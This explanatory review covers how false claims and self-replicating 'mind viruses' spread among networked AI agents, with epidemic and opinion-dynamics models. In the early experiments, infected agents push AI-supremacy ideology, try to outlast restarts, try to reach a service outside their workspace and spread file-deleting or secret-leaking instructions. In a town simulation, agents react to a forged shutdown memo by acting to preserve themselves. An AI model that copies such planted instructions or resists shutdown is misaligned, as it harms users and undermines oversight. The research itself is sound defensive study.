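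Infected agents sometimes dropped their assigned work. In one run, a team of Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. In runs with the AI supremacy virus, Gemini 3 Flash agents wrote manifestos, tried to make the ideology survive restarts, and discussed converting or "purging" teammates that hadn't joined. The most serious action, an attempt to reach a service outside the agents' workspace, happened in one run out of 20 and did no real harm.

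These results came from a network where the first agent could message everyone. In a second network, it could message only one teammate, which could message the rest, and the idea spread far less. The first recipient sometimes passed it on successfully, but usually it spread no further. The researchers had tuned the messages in the fully connected network, where the first agent could do most of the persuading itself, so a message could succeed there without making its recipients good persuaders.

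### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, took ten turns each and could exchange messages. The researchers then wiped the context of any newly infected agent and paired it with agents that had never seen the virus. Each agent had its own computer, so the idea could reach the next meeting only through the infected agent's own files. The set-up copied OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Besides an ordinary memory file, each agent had an editable "soul" file describing its character and goals. The software inserted this file into the agent's instructions whenever the agent woke.

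Here an agent counted as infected if its files contained the virus and would probably prompt it to spread the virus when it next woke up. For the ideologies, the researchers also asked indirect questions to check whether the agent still held the original view. For example, they asked it for help with shutting down a set of old AI agents.

In some chains, the virus kept spreading just as well from hop to hop while the ideology faded. A call to recognise the rights of AI systems turned into a custom of greeting other agents as real minds. A claim about American dominance became a remark about the kind of computer that the agents ran on. These chains would have looked like complete successes if infection had been measured only by whether agents were still passing something on.

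Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this drift. Most agents kept their original soul file and added the new idea to it, so the idea blended with the default instructions to be helpful. Agents also retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it more acceptable to the next agent. Even if each retelling had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the central claim, the claim would survive ten retellings only about 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

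Exact copying keeps a message from changing as it spreads, so the tenth agent receives the same words as the first. The automated search found this solution by itself, and the viruses that kept their ideology over many hops contained a request to reproduce at least part of the text exactly. The researchers compare them to a quine, a computer program that outputs its own source code. Exact copying also preserves the request to pass the message on, which a paraphrase can lose, ending the chain.

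The researchers also tested viruses that spread an action instead of a belief. Four of these were meant to make agents advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly mark files in a code project, delete a user's files, or install software from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. But agents didn't always carry out the action. Some inspected the unknown software and declined to run it. A fifth virus, meant to leak secrets, failed completely on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

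Agents were much more likely to spread the virus if they stored it in their soul file. This happened in 88 per cent of cases, and those carriers infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. Carriers that stored it in another file succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never tried. When they woke up, the instruction to spread the virus wasn't in view, and they overlooked or ignored it. Letta's core memory, which kept a planted instruction in view for 20 sessions, has the same weakness as the soul file.

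These rates indicate how many meetings a virus needs in order to spread. If each meeting with an uninfected agent succeeds with probability $p$, a carrier that has $k$ such meetings infects $kp$ agents on average. The number of carriers tends to grow if $kp$ is above 1, so each carrier needs more than $1/p$ meetings. Two are enough at a success rate of 55 per cent, while six are needed at 17 per cent. Meetings with agents that already carry the virus don't count, so growth slows as the virus spreads.

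### What stops the copying

More capable models generally resisted better in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers placed a virus in its soul file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less when its soul file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was one exception. It had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action viruses as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

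Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to infect. Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread, mainly because carriers focused on those tasks and failed to pass the virus on. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced the spread, by making them more suspicious of strangers.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the soul file warning agents about self-spreading ideas. It gave agents near-total immunity, even when the researchers searched for new viruses designed to get past it. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to remove the virus from its files.

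This is a far better result than the reminder to think independently achieved against ordinary false claims. The experiments used different models, which may explain some of the difference. A simpler explanation is that a request to copy a message into one's permanent instructions and send it to others is unusual, so an agent can learn to recognise it from a single paragraph. The false article about the Rowan wristband contained no such request and looked like any other product page, so a general warning didn't help the agents identify it as false.

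Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They take substantial resources to develop, and a virus that works on one model often fails on another. An attacker usually has easier options. On a shared computer, compromising one agent may be enough, and on a social network, flooding the site with posts is simpler. When the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their usual viruses failed to spread. Other posts diluted the message, and reposts diluted it further. Only a version combined with a conventional computer virus had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start a mind virus but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

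The chain experiment probably overstates the danger in some ways, because its agents started with little to do and a partner already connected, and they could rewrite their own instructions. But the researchers didn't try established jailbreaking techniques, which a determined attacker would use. The risk could also grow as companies link more specialised agents, since a message passed along a chain may then be the only way to reach an agent with special permissions. A virus that has spread widely would be hard to remove, because any carrier missed in the clean-up could reinfect the others.

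### Sixteen days in eight worlds

Most of these experiments last a few rounds or meetings. Emergence, a startup that builds tools for AI applications, ran a longer one in 2026. It created eight simulated towns, each with ten agents that worked, voted, built tools and kept memories. According to Inc. Russia, seven towns each ran on a single model and the eighth mixed several. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) mentions only seven towns. Most towns ran for 16 days, but the Grok 4.3 town ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy.

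Emergence attacked the towns with malicious instructions, with false information, and by exposing agents' private memories to others. Techno-Science reports that no town withstood all three attacks. There was only one town per model, so the differences between towns may be due as much to luck as to the models. Emergence also designed the environment to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen elsewhere.

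The malicious instructions arrived between the fourth and seventh days, first through a link from a stranger, then in a message that seemed to come from a fellow resident, and finally in the text of a message itself. In all seven remaining towns, agents recognised the danger and warned the others. Some kept interacting with the content anyway, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again. Anyone who checked the agents' safety straight after the attack could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

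On the tenth day, every agent saw a memo, forged in the name of the town's administrator, claiming that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. Inc. Russia reports that no town checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the agents in the Gemini town had passed an act to preserve their legacy, and over the next five days they amended their constitution several times and abolished the central bank. In the DeepSeek town, several agents investigated the memo and published a rebuttal after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false claim kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to reject it publicly, and by then their town had already accumulated a body of discussion about the invented threat.

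## When a false claim dies out and when it spreads

A false claim can die out even while some agents are still passing it on, as long as agents drop it faster than they spread it. Epidemiologists study the same balance between infection and recovery. In their simplest model, SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible), each agent either holds the claim or doesn't, and one that drops it can pick it up again.

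Whether a false claim spreads or dies out depends on two rates. The transmission rate, $\beta$ (beta), is the rate at which an agent that holds the claim gets any one neighbour to adopt it. The correction rate, $\delta$ (delta), is the rate at which such an agent drops the claim, for example because it checks the source. With a correction rate of 0.25 per round, an agent holds the claim for four rounds on average. Early in an outbreak, an agent with $k$ neighbours therefore passes the claim to about $\beta k/\delta$ of them, which is called the reproduction number. If every agent has the same number of links, the claim tends to spread when this number is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

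### A threshold for any network

Networks with hubs need a better rule, because agents differ in how many others they can contaminate. An early model of computer viruses, by Kephart and White, used the average number of links. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, instead wrote an equation for each node, extending a conference paper of theirs from 2003. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2008), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, give a continuous-time version:

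$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\beta\,(1-p_i)\sum_j M_{ij}\,p_j-\delta\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim, and $M$ is the adjacency matrix, with $M_{ij}=1$ if agent $j$ can send messages to agent $i$. The first term represents new adoption, and it contains $1-p_i$ because only an agent without the claim can adopt it. The last term represents correction.

The equation uses a mean-field approximation, which treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent even though one often got the claim from the other. Without this approximation, one has to track every combination of agents with and without the claim, which is 1,024 for 10 agents and over a million for 20.

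Early in an outbreak every $p_i$ is small, so $1-p_i$ is close to 1 and the equations become linear:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{p}}{dt}\approx(\beta M-\delta I)\,\mathbf{p}$$

The identity matrix $I$ has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Now suppose that the probabilities $\mathbf p$ form an eigenvector of $M$ whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius, $\rho$. Multiplying by $M$ then just scales them by $\rho$, so they grow at the rate $\beta\rho-\delta$. No other pattern grows faster. The claim therefore dies out if $\beta\rho$ is less than $\delta$, or

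$$\frac{\beta}{\delta}<\frac{1}{\rho}$$

Chakrabarti and colleagues found that below this threshold a virus disappears exponentially fast. Van Mieghem and colleagues considered the earlier derivation approximate and proved the threshold rigorously within the mean-field model.

### Ten agents in three networks

The table applies the rule to ten agents, with a transmission rate $\beta$ of 0.1 per link per round and a correction rate $\delta$ of 0.25 per round, so $\beta/\delta$ is 0.4 in all three networks.

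| | Ring | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 10 | 9 | 45 |
| Average degree | 2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Spectral radius | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Threshold for $\beta/\delta$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Early growth rate per round | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.65 |
| Long-run share holding the claim (mean-field) | 0% | 10% | 72% |

The ring and the star have almost the same number of links, but the claim is below the threshold in the ring and above it in the star. A rule based on average degree would predict that the claim spreads more easily in the ring, because the star has slightly fewer links per agent.

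The star is more vulnerable because its hub can contaminate 3.6 agents on average ($0.1\times9/0.25$). Each outer agent can contaminate only 0.4, since its one neighbour is the hub. In two steps, from the hub to the outer agents and back, the claim multiplies by $3.6\times0.4=1.44$, or 1.2 per step, which equals $\beta\rho/\delta$. Averaging the reproduction numbers of all ten agents gives 0.72, which would wrongly place the claim below the threshold.

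Agents also differ in how carefully they check. *Heterogeneous Recovery Rates against SIS Epidemics in Directed Networks* (2014) gives a condition for a false claim to die out in this case, using each agent's own correction rate in place of the common $\delta$ in the linear equation. For the star, the hub's correction rate times the outer agents' rate must be at least $9\beta^2$, or 0.09. With the outer agents at 0.25, raising the hub's rate from 0.25 to 0.36 is enough. If the hub stayed at 0.25, all nine outer agents would have to reach 0.36. If a team has one careful checker, the hub is therefore the best place for it.

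### What the threshold leaves out

In a finite group, a claim that nobody reintroduces always dies out, because at some point every agent will happen to have dropped it at once. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that this could take as long as the age of the universe. The threshold is useful because it separates claims that disappear quickly from claims that may last a very long time.

In small groups, a claim above the threshold may still disappear quickly. In the mean-field approximation, the claim persists in the star, with about one agent in ten holding it on average. But a lone holder can easily drop the claim before passing it on, and then the claim is gone. Without the approximation, a claim starting at the hub of the star lasts about 11 rounds on average. In the complete graph, a claim starting with one agent lasts about 660 rounds on average, including the many runs in which it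 disappears almost at once.

According to *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound* (2014), the true threshold is never below $1/\rho$. The estimate $1/\rho$ is very accurate for some networks, such as the complete graph, but less accurate for others, such as the star. The same lower bound holds in the SIR model, where an agent that has dropped the claim never adopts it again. A ratio below $1/\rho$ is therefore good evidence that a claim will fade, but a ratio slightly above it is much weaker evidence that the claim will spread.

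### Gossip protocols

Engineers use epidemic growth deliberately to deliver updates. In a gossip protocol, each computer regularly picks another at random and exchanges news with it. Large databases such as Cassandra and Dynamo use such protocols because they need no central coordinator and keep working when machines fail. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, propose using them among AI agents too. They describe the number of informed agents, $I$, in a population of $N$ with the logistic equation:

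$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which each informed agent contacts others. Growth is almost exponential at first, then slows as informed agents increasingly contact others that already have the update. An update that starts with one agent reaches half the population after $\ln(N-1)/\beta$ rounds. With one contact per round, that takes about 7 rounds for 1,000 agents and 14 for a million.

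Late in the spread, how quickly the remaining agents get an update depends on who starts the exchange. When 990 of 1,000 agents have the update, an informed agent that "pushes" it to a random peer reaches an uninformed one only about 1 per cent of the time. An uninformed agent that "pulls" from a random peer gets the update about 99 per cent of the time. Many protocols therefore do both. They may also stop passing on an update once it has probably reached most agents, to save traffic.

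The logistic equation has no correction rate, so an update spreads no matter how few contacts each agent makes. This suits a database whose machines trust one another, but a false update would spread just as fast. Some protocols settle conflicts between copies by keeping the most recent version, so a false update replaces an older true one. Khan and colleagues list trust among the problems still to solve. Reducing a network's spectral radius would slow true updates as well as false ones. Niu and colleagues express this trade-off as a mathematical bound.

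### Fitting the model to language-model agents

Xie and colleagues fitted a similar model to teams of language-model agents. Their version runs in rounds, and $\beta$ is the probability that one neighbour's message makes an agent adopt the claim. If $s_j$ is the probability that neighbour $j$ currently holds the claim, an agent without it adopts it in the next round with probability

$$1-\prod_j(1-\beta s_j)$$

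where the product runs over the neighbours it hears from. Each neighbour gets an independent attempt, and one success is enough.

To measure $\beta$ and $\delta$, the researchers gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded how many agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials per network.

| Network | Fitted $\beta$ | Fitted $\delta$ | Final share with the codeword |
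|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves miss the observed averages by about 3 to 7 percentage points, but this is limited evidence for the model because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match four data points per network. They also started every agent in the model at the same level of contamination, which obscures the effect of where the codeword began. Their calibration didn't include the most useful test, estimating the rates in one network and using them to predict the outcome in another.

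Such a prediction would probably have failed. The transmission rate should depend only on the agents, since the adjacency matrix accounts for the network, but the fitted rate is 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the complete graph. This may be because agents pay less attention to each message when they receive more of them. If so, adding links increases spread by less than the spectral radius implies.

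The codeword is also a poor substitute for a false claim. An agent can copy a codeword without believing anything and has no reason to correct it, which may be why the fitted correction rates are near zero. At such low rates, almost any network with loops is far above the threshold, so the experiment can't test whether the threshold is in the right place.

The threshold fails for the one-way chain. The chain's spectral radius is zero because it has no loops, yet the codeword reached 92 per cent of agents.

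Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of attacks that planted false claims in teams doing real tasks. The average squared error was 0.029, or misses of roughly 17 percentage points. The shape of the network wasn't enough to predict the outcome. Two of the systems, CrewAI and LangGraph, both use a star with a manager at the centre, but the attacks contaminated the final result in 42 per cent of CrewAI runs and almost all LangGraph runs.

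The attack's success depended heavily on how the claim was worded. When the attacker simply inserted the false claim, the attack rarely succeeded, except in one system on one type of task, where it worked 46.7 per cent of the time. When the attacker presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time in every system except CrewAI. In the model, rewording a claim can raise $\beta$ enough to make an otherwise harmless claim take over the team, even if the network stays the same.

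The runs in which the researchers filtered messages between agents are a better test of the threshold. The table gives the threshold margin, $\beta\rho-\delta$, which should be negative for the claim to die out.

| System | Filter | Margin | Final share contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (star) | None | 0.65 | 80% |
| LangGraph (star) | Light | 0.12 | 18% |
| LangGraph (star) | Strict | 0.07 | 4% |
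| AutoGen (complete graph) | None | 0.68 | 76% |
| AutoGen (complete graph) | Light | 0.15 | 17% |
| AutoGen (complete graph) | Strict | 0.15 | 8% |

Runs with a smaller margin generally had less contamination. But the margin was still positive in every filtered run, even where only 4 per cent of agents ended up contaminated. The claim might have grown in a longer run. Either way, the margin is useful for comparing systems but doesn't mark the boundary between safe and unsafe ones. Xie and colleagues likewise call their criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

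The model's qualitative prediction about hubs was more accurate. In a star network, a claim should spread further if it starts at the hub, because the fastest-growing pattern gives the hub the most weight. In CrewAI, the infection rate was 100 per cent when the manager started with the false claim and 15.9 per cent when a worker did. In LangGraph, the rates were 100 and 9.7 per cent.

### A reproduction number for hallucinations

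Jamshidi models the spread of hallucinations among six agents, two running each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the sender is confident and influential in the network, and if the claim fits what the agent already thinks. These adoption probabilities form a matrix, $P$. Its spectral radius determines whether hallucinations spread or die out, apart from new ones that agents invent.

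Jamshidi defines the reproduction number differently, as the average row sum of $P$. This equals the spectral radius if all the rows have the same sum, but it can be too low when influence is uneven. In the ten-agent star, for example, the average is 0.72 but the true growth factor is 1.2.

Jamshidi compared agents connected in a ring, a fully connected network and a scale-free network, which has a few hubs and many agents with few links. The agents answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion while an adversary planted false claims. The amplification factor is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first.

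| Network | Reproduction number | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 1.45 |

The ranking fits the theory, but the results don't match the predicted threshold of 1. Hallucinations should fade when the reproduction number is below 1, yet in the ring, where it was 0.86, they increased by 18 per cent. New hallucinations in each round or uneven influence among agents could explain this. The same problem affects the paper's main defence, which reduces the influence of unreliable agents. Jamshidi reports that it lowers the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81 and calls this a shift to "controlled attenuation", but hallucinations still grew by 8 per cent.

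There are also reasons to doubt the reproduction numbers. The paper describes no procedure for fitting the weights in the adoption formula, so it is unclear how the numbers follow from what the agents did. The value for a group under no attack is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. An agent working alone also gets 0.34, although it has no other agent to pass a hallucination to. The results weakly support the idea that hubs and dense links help errors spread, but they don't support treating a reproduction number of 1 as a safety limit.

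### When one source is not enough

All these models assume that an agent can adopt a claim after a single exposure, which sociologists call simple contagion. Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that many beliefs and behaviours spread differently, because people want confirmation from several others before adopting them. They called this complex contagion. Clusters of people who share many contacts help this kind of spread, while links between distant parts of the network may help little.

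Two networks of ten agents show the difference. In the clustered network, the agents sit in a circle and each is linked to the two nearest agents on each side. In the unclustered network, the agents form two groups of five, and each agent is linked to four agents in the other group and none in its own, so no two linked agents share a contact. Every agent in both networks has four links, so both networks have a spectral radius of 4 and the same epidemic threshold.

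Suppose two linked agents start with a false claim, nobody corrects it, and agents always adopt it once they have heard it from enough neighbours. The table shows how many agents hold the claim after each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered, one source needed | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unclustered, one source needed | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
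| Clustered, two sources needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Unclustered, two sources needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When one source is enough, the claim spreads faster at first in the unclustered network, because the two starting agents reach different neighbours. When agents need two sources, the claim never spreads beyond the starting pair, because no third agent hears from both. But if the claim starts with two agents in the same group of five, which share three neighbours in the other group, it reaches all ten agents in three rounds. An attacker who controls two agents would therefore want to pick a pair with shared neighbours.

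The calculation behind the epidemic threshold also fails when agents need confirmation. If a small fraction $y$ of agents hold the claim, the chance that two given neighbours both hold it is about $y^2$, which is much smaller than $y$. Correction therefore outpaces adoption at first, whatever the rates, but a larger outbreak can still grow. Suppose that agents mix evenly, and that adoption happens at the rate $g\,y^2(1-y)$, where $g$ is a constant, and correction at the rate $\delta y$. The two rates balance when $y(1-y)=\delta/g$. If $\delta/g$ is 0.16, the balance points are 20 and 80 per cent. A claim held by fewer than 20 per cent of agents dies out, but one held by slightly more grows until 80 per cent hold it. A safety test that planted the claim in one agent would be falsely reassuring, because the claim would disappear even though it could spread from a larger group.

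### Telling the two kinds of spread apart

Language-model agents seem capable of accepting a false claim either from a single source or only after several confirmations. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a GPT-5.5 agent accepted the fake wristband only after several apparent confirmations, while Qwen3-8B accepted most fabricated claims after finding one false article. The codeword experiment also shows that simple copying does not always require two sources, because each agent in the one-way chain heard from only one other agent.

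The most direct way to test whether agents need confirmation is to show them the same claim from one, two, three or four sources, with the number chosen at random, and measure how often they adopt it. If they need confirmation, adoption should stay low after one source and jump at the second or third. Under the formula used by Xie and colleagues, with $\beta$ at 0.37, adoption should instead rise from 37 per cent with one source to 60, 75 and 84 per cent, with each source adding less than the one before. Choosing the number at random matters because, in an ordinary run, agents with many contaminated neighbours have usually also been in the discussion longer.

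Experimenters can also compare three messages from one sender with one message from each of three senders. The two should work about equally well if each message is just another chance to persuade, but three senders should work much better if agents are looking for confirmation. Experimenters can also rewire the network so that each agent keeps the same number of links but shares fewer contacts with its neighbours. Simple contagion should then speed up or stay about the same, while complex contagion should slow down or stop.

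If one exposure is enough to spread a claim, links between separate clusters are good candidates for a designer to remove, because they carry the claim into groups it hasn't reached. If agents need confirmation, removing those links may achieve little, and it would be better to reduce the overlap between agents' contacts or to show agents when several reports come from the same source.

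## How trust weights determine what a group ends up believing

In the epidemic models, an agent either holds a false claim or doesn't. Many judgments come in degrees instead. An agent may be 60 per cent sure of something, or settle on 67 million after hearing estimates of 50 and 84. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of such judgments, in which each agent keeps replacing its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own:

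$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the trust weight agent $i$ gives agent $j$. The weights each agent gives add up to 1.

### Why averaging leads to agreement

Suppose the reader, the analyst and the checker form a chain with the analyst in the middle. Each gives equal weight to itself and to each agent it hears from. The reader starts with the false revenue figure of 84 million, and the other two start with the correct figure of 50 million.

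| Round | Reader | Analyst | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.6 |
| Long run | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 |

An average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion can't rise and the lowest can't fall. If every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, each starting opinion eventually affects everyone, and the range of opinions shrinks towards zero. Exceptions include two agents that each adopt the other's opinion outright and so swap opinions for ever. In a connected network, such cycles can't persist if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) proves convergence using Markov chains, the mathematics of random movement between states. DeGroot also took his results from Markov chain theory.

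To find where the group ends up, give each agent an influence $c_i$, choosing the numbers so that they add up to 1 and satisfy

$$c_j=\sum_i c_i\,W_{ij}$$

In matrix terms, $c$ is a left eigenvector of $W$, meaning that multiplying the row $c$ by the matrix gives $c$ back. Its eigenvalue is 1, the largest that a matrix of averages can have. Now consider the influence-weighted sum of everyone's opinions after one more round:

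$$\sum_i c_i\,x_i(t+1)=\sum_i\sum_j c_i\,W_{ij}\,x_j(t)=\sum_j c_j\,x_j(t)$$

The sum never changes, and once all the agents agree, it equals their shared opinion, so that opinion must be $\sum_i c_i x_i(0)$. Each agent's influence $c_i$ is therefore the weight of its starting opinion in the final consensus.

In the chain, the influences are 2/7 for the reader, 3/7 for the analyst and 2/7 for the checker, which gives the consensus of 59.7 million. If the analyst had made the error instead, the consensus would have been 64.6 million. The equation for $c_j$ shows that an agent gains more influence when an influential agent trusts it than when an obscure one trusts it equally.

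### When a large group finds the truth

Averaging can make a group more accurate than any of its members. Suppose that each agent starts with the truth plus a random error, that the errors are independent and average zero, and that they all have variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of their typical size). The variance of the consensus is then

$$\sigma^2\sum_i c_i^2\;\le\;\sigma^2\max_i c_i$$

*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025), a review, states that the error vanishes in large groups if and only if the largest influence of any single agent shrinks to zero. This condition comes from 2010 work by Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson.

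A ring with equal weights meets the condition, because each of its $n$ agents has an influence of $1/n$. In a star where every agent gives equal weight to itself and to everyone it hears from, the hub's influence is $n/(3n-2)$. This is 36 per cent with ten agents and stays above a third however many are added, so the star fails the condition and the hub's error never averages out. A small group of agents can have the same effect if its combined influence on everyone else stays above some fixed level as the network grows.

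According to *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023), Golub and Jackson found that whether a group reaches the truth doesn't depend on how fast its members come to agree. The condition for reaching the truth also assumes that agents' errors are independent. No choice of trust weights will remove an error that every agent took from the same web page.

### Agents that influence without listening

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009; journal version 2010) studies "forceful" agents, which change others' opinions but rarely change their own. In the model, agents meet in pairs at random. When two ordinary agents meet, both adopt the average of their opinions. When a forceful agent influences another agent, it keeps its own opinion and the other moves at least halfway towards that opinion.

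The model assumes that even forceful agents listen occasionally, so everyone still reaches agreement, but the opinion they agree on depends on the order of the meetings. Without forceful agents, the group always settles on the exact average of its starting opinions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore measure an agent's excess influence as its expected share in the consensus minus $1/n$, its share in that average.

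An agent gains influence over the group's consensus by changing its opinion less often than the others do. Suppose that every pair meets equally often and that each meeting moves an ordinary agent halfway to the other's opinion. One forceful agent moves halfway in only one meeting out of ten and otherwise keeps its opinion. Its expected influence on the consensus is then ten times that of each ordinary agent. This gives it 10/19, or about 53 per cent, of the total influence in a group of ten, and about 9 per cent in a group of 100.

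The harm also depends on whom the forceful agent listens to. In a well-connected network, it hears from the rest of the group and moderates its views before it has influenced everyone. In a network of loosely connected clusters, it may hear mainly from agents it has already persuaded, who repeat its own opinion back to it as apparent confirmation. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a news outlet that gets all its information from a small circle and influences everyone else. All members of the circle have the same excess influence, even those with no direct link to the outlet, because their opinions blend before reaching the outlet.

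If one agent never listens to others and everyone else keeps averaging, the whole group eventually adopts that agent's opinion. If several such agents hold different opinions, the random meetings keep pulling the others back and forth, and their opinions never settle. To address this weakness, *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) proposes approximate versions of averaging intended to withstand agents that break the averaging rule.

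### Adding stubbornness

Honest agents may also hold on to their starting opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to DeGroot's model in 1990. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) writes their model with an openness $s_i$ for each agent, which gives

$$x_i(t+1)=s_i\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

An agent with openness 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with openness 0 never moves. At a fixed point, another round changes nothing. Writing $S$ for the diagonal matrix of openness values and solving for the opinions gives

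$$x^*=(I-SW)^{-1}(I-S)\,x(0)$$

*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states that the spectral radius of $SW$ is below 1 if every agent can reach every other and at least one is somewhat stubborn. The inverse therefore exists, and opinions converge to $x^*$ from any start. Agents usually still disagree at the fixed point because each remains partly attached to its own starting opinion.

Now take $n$ honest agents that start at 0, where 0 means certainty that a claim is false, and one liar that stays at 1. Everyone has a link to everyone else, and each honest agent has openness $L$ and weights the other $n$ agents equally. By symmetry, the honest agents all settle at the same opinion $x$, which must satisfy

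$$x=L\,\frac{(n-1)x+1}{n}\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{L}{n-L(n-1)}$$

| Openness $L$ | 2 honest agents | 10 honest agents | 100 honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten honest agents and an openness of 0.8, the liar's message moves each of them to 0.08 in the first round. They end up at 0.29 because in later rounds they also respond to one another's opinions, which the liar has already shifted. The liar pulls the honest agents past 0.5 if the openness $L$ is greater than $n/(n+1)$, which is about 0.91 for ten agents.

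If the honest agents are completely open, adding more of them delays the outcome but doesn't change it. With $n$ honest agents, their distance from the liar's belief is multiplied by $(n-1)/n$ each round. After ten rounds, ten honest agents have moved 65% of the way to the liar's belief, while a hundred have moved only 10%. A short discussion may therefore end before a large group comes close to the liar's belief.

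Estimates of openness for language models fall in the range where small differences have a large effect on final opinions. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the model to agents running several language models and estimated their average openness at 0.82 for GPT-4o mini and 0.98 for Mistral Large. In the worked case with ten honest agents, those values give final opinions of 0.32 and 0.82. The figure for Mistral Large is less reliable because the model fitted its agents worst.

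### One attacker among language models

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues tested whether the Friedkin-Johnsen model describes a group under attack in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026). Groups of four, six or eight agents, all running the same model, spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view. In *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a press release from the science news service idw, Abedini explains that such an attacker just keeps arguing through the ordinary channels, without taking control of other agents or changing their instructions.

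In one discussion, a user wanted to send a text message and check an account balance. All five honest agents at first chose the right tool, SMS_v2. The attacker, at the edge of a star network, argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the correct tool was petFood. The hub changed its answer in the first round of discussion, the other four followed in the next, and none of the five changed back.

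In every round, each agent reported its probability for each of the five options. The agents didn't apply the averaging formula themselves. Abedini and colleagues fitted it afterwards, searching for the trust weights and two other parameters that minimised the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the reported ones. The other parameters are stubbornness, $\gamma$, which is the weight on the starting belief, and inertia, $\alpha$, which is the share of the remaining weight that an agent gives to its current belief. Together they determine the openness in the worked case:

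$$L=\frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

When $\gamma$ is 0.1, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers $L$ from 0.82 to 0.64. But when $\gamma$ is zero, $L$ is 1 for any $\alpha$ below 1, so an agent that changes its mind slowly but has no attachment to its starting belief still ends up agreeing with the liar.

The model fitted the data closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in beliefs that it accounts for) of 0.85 to 0.98 across six language models and both sets of questions. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, $R^2$ ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. This is a fairly easy test because the discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast that repeated the beliefs from round 7 might also have done well.

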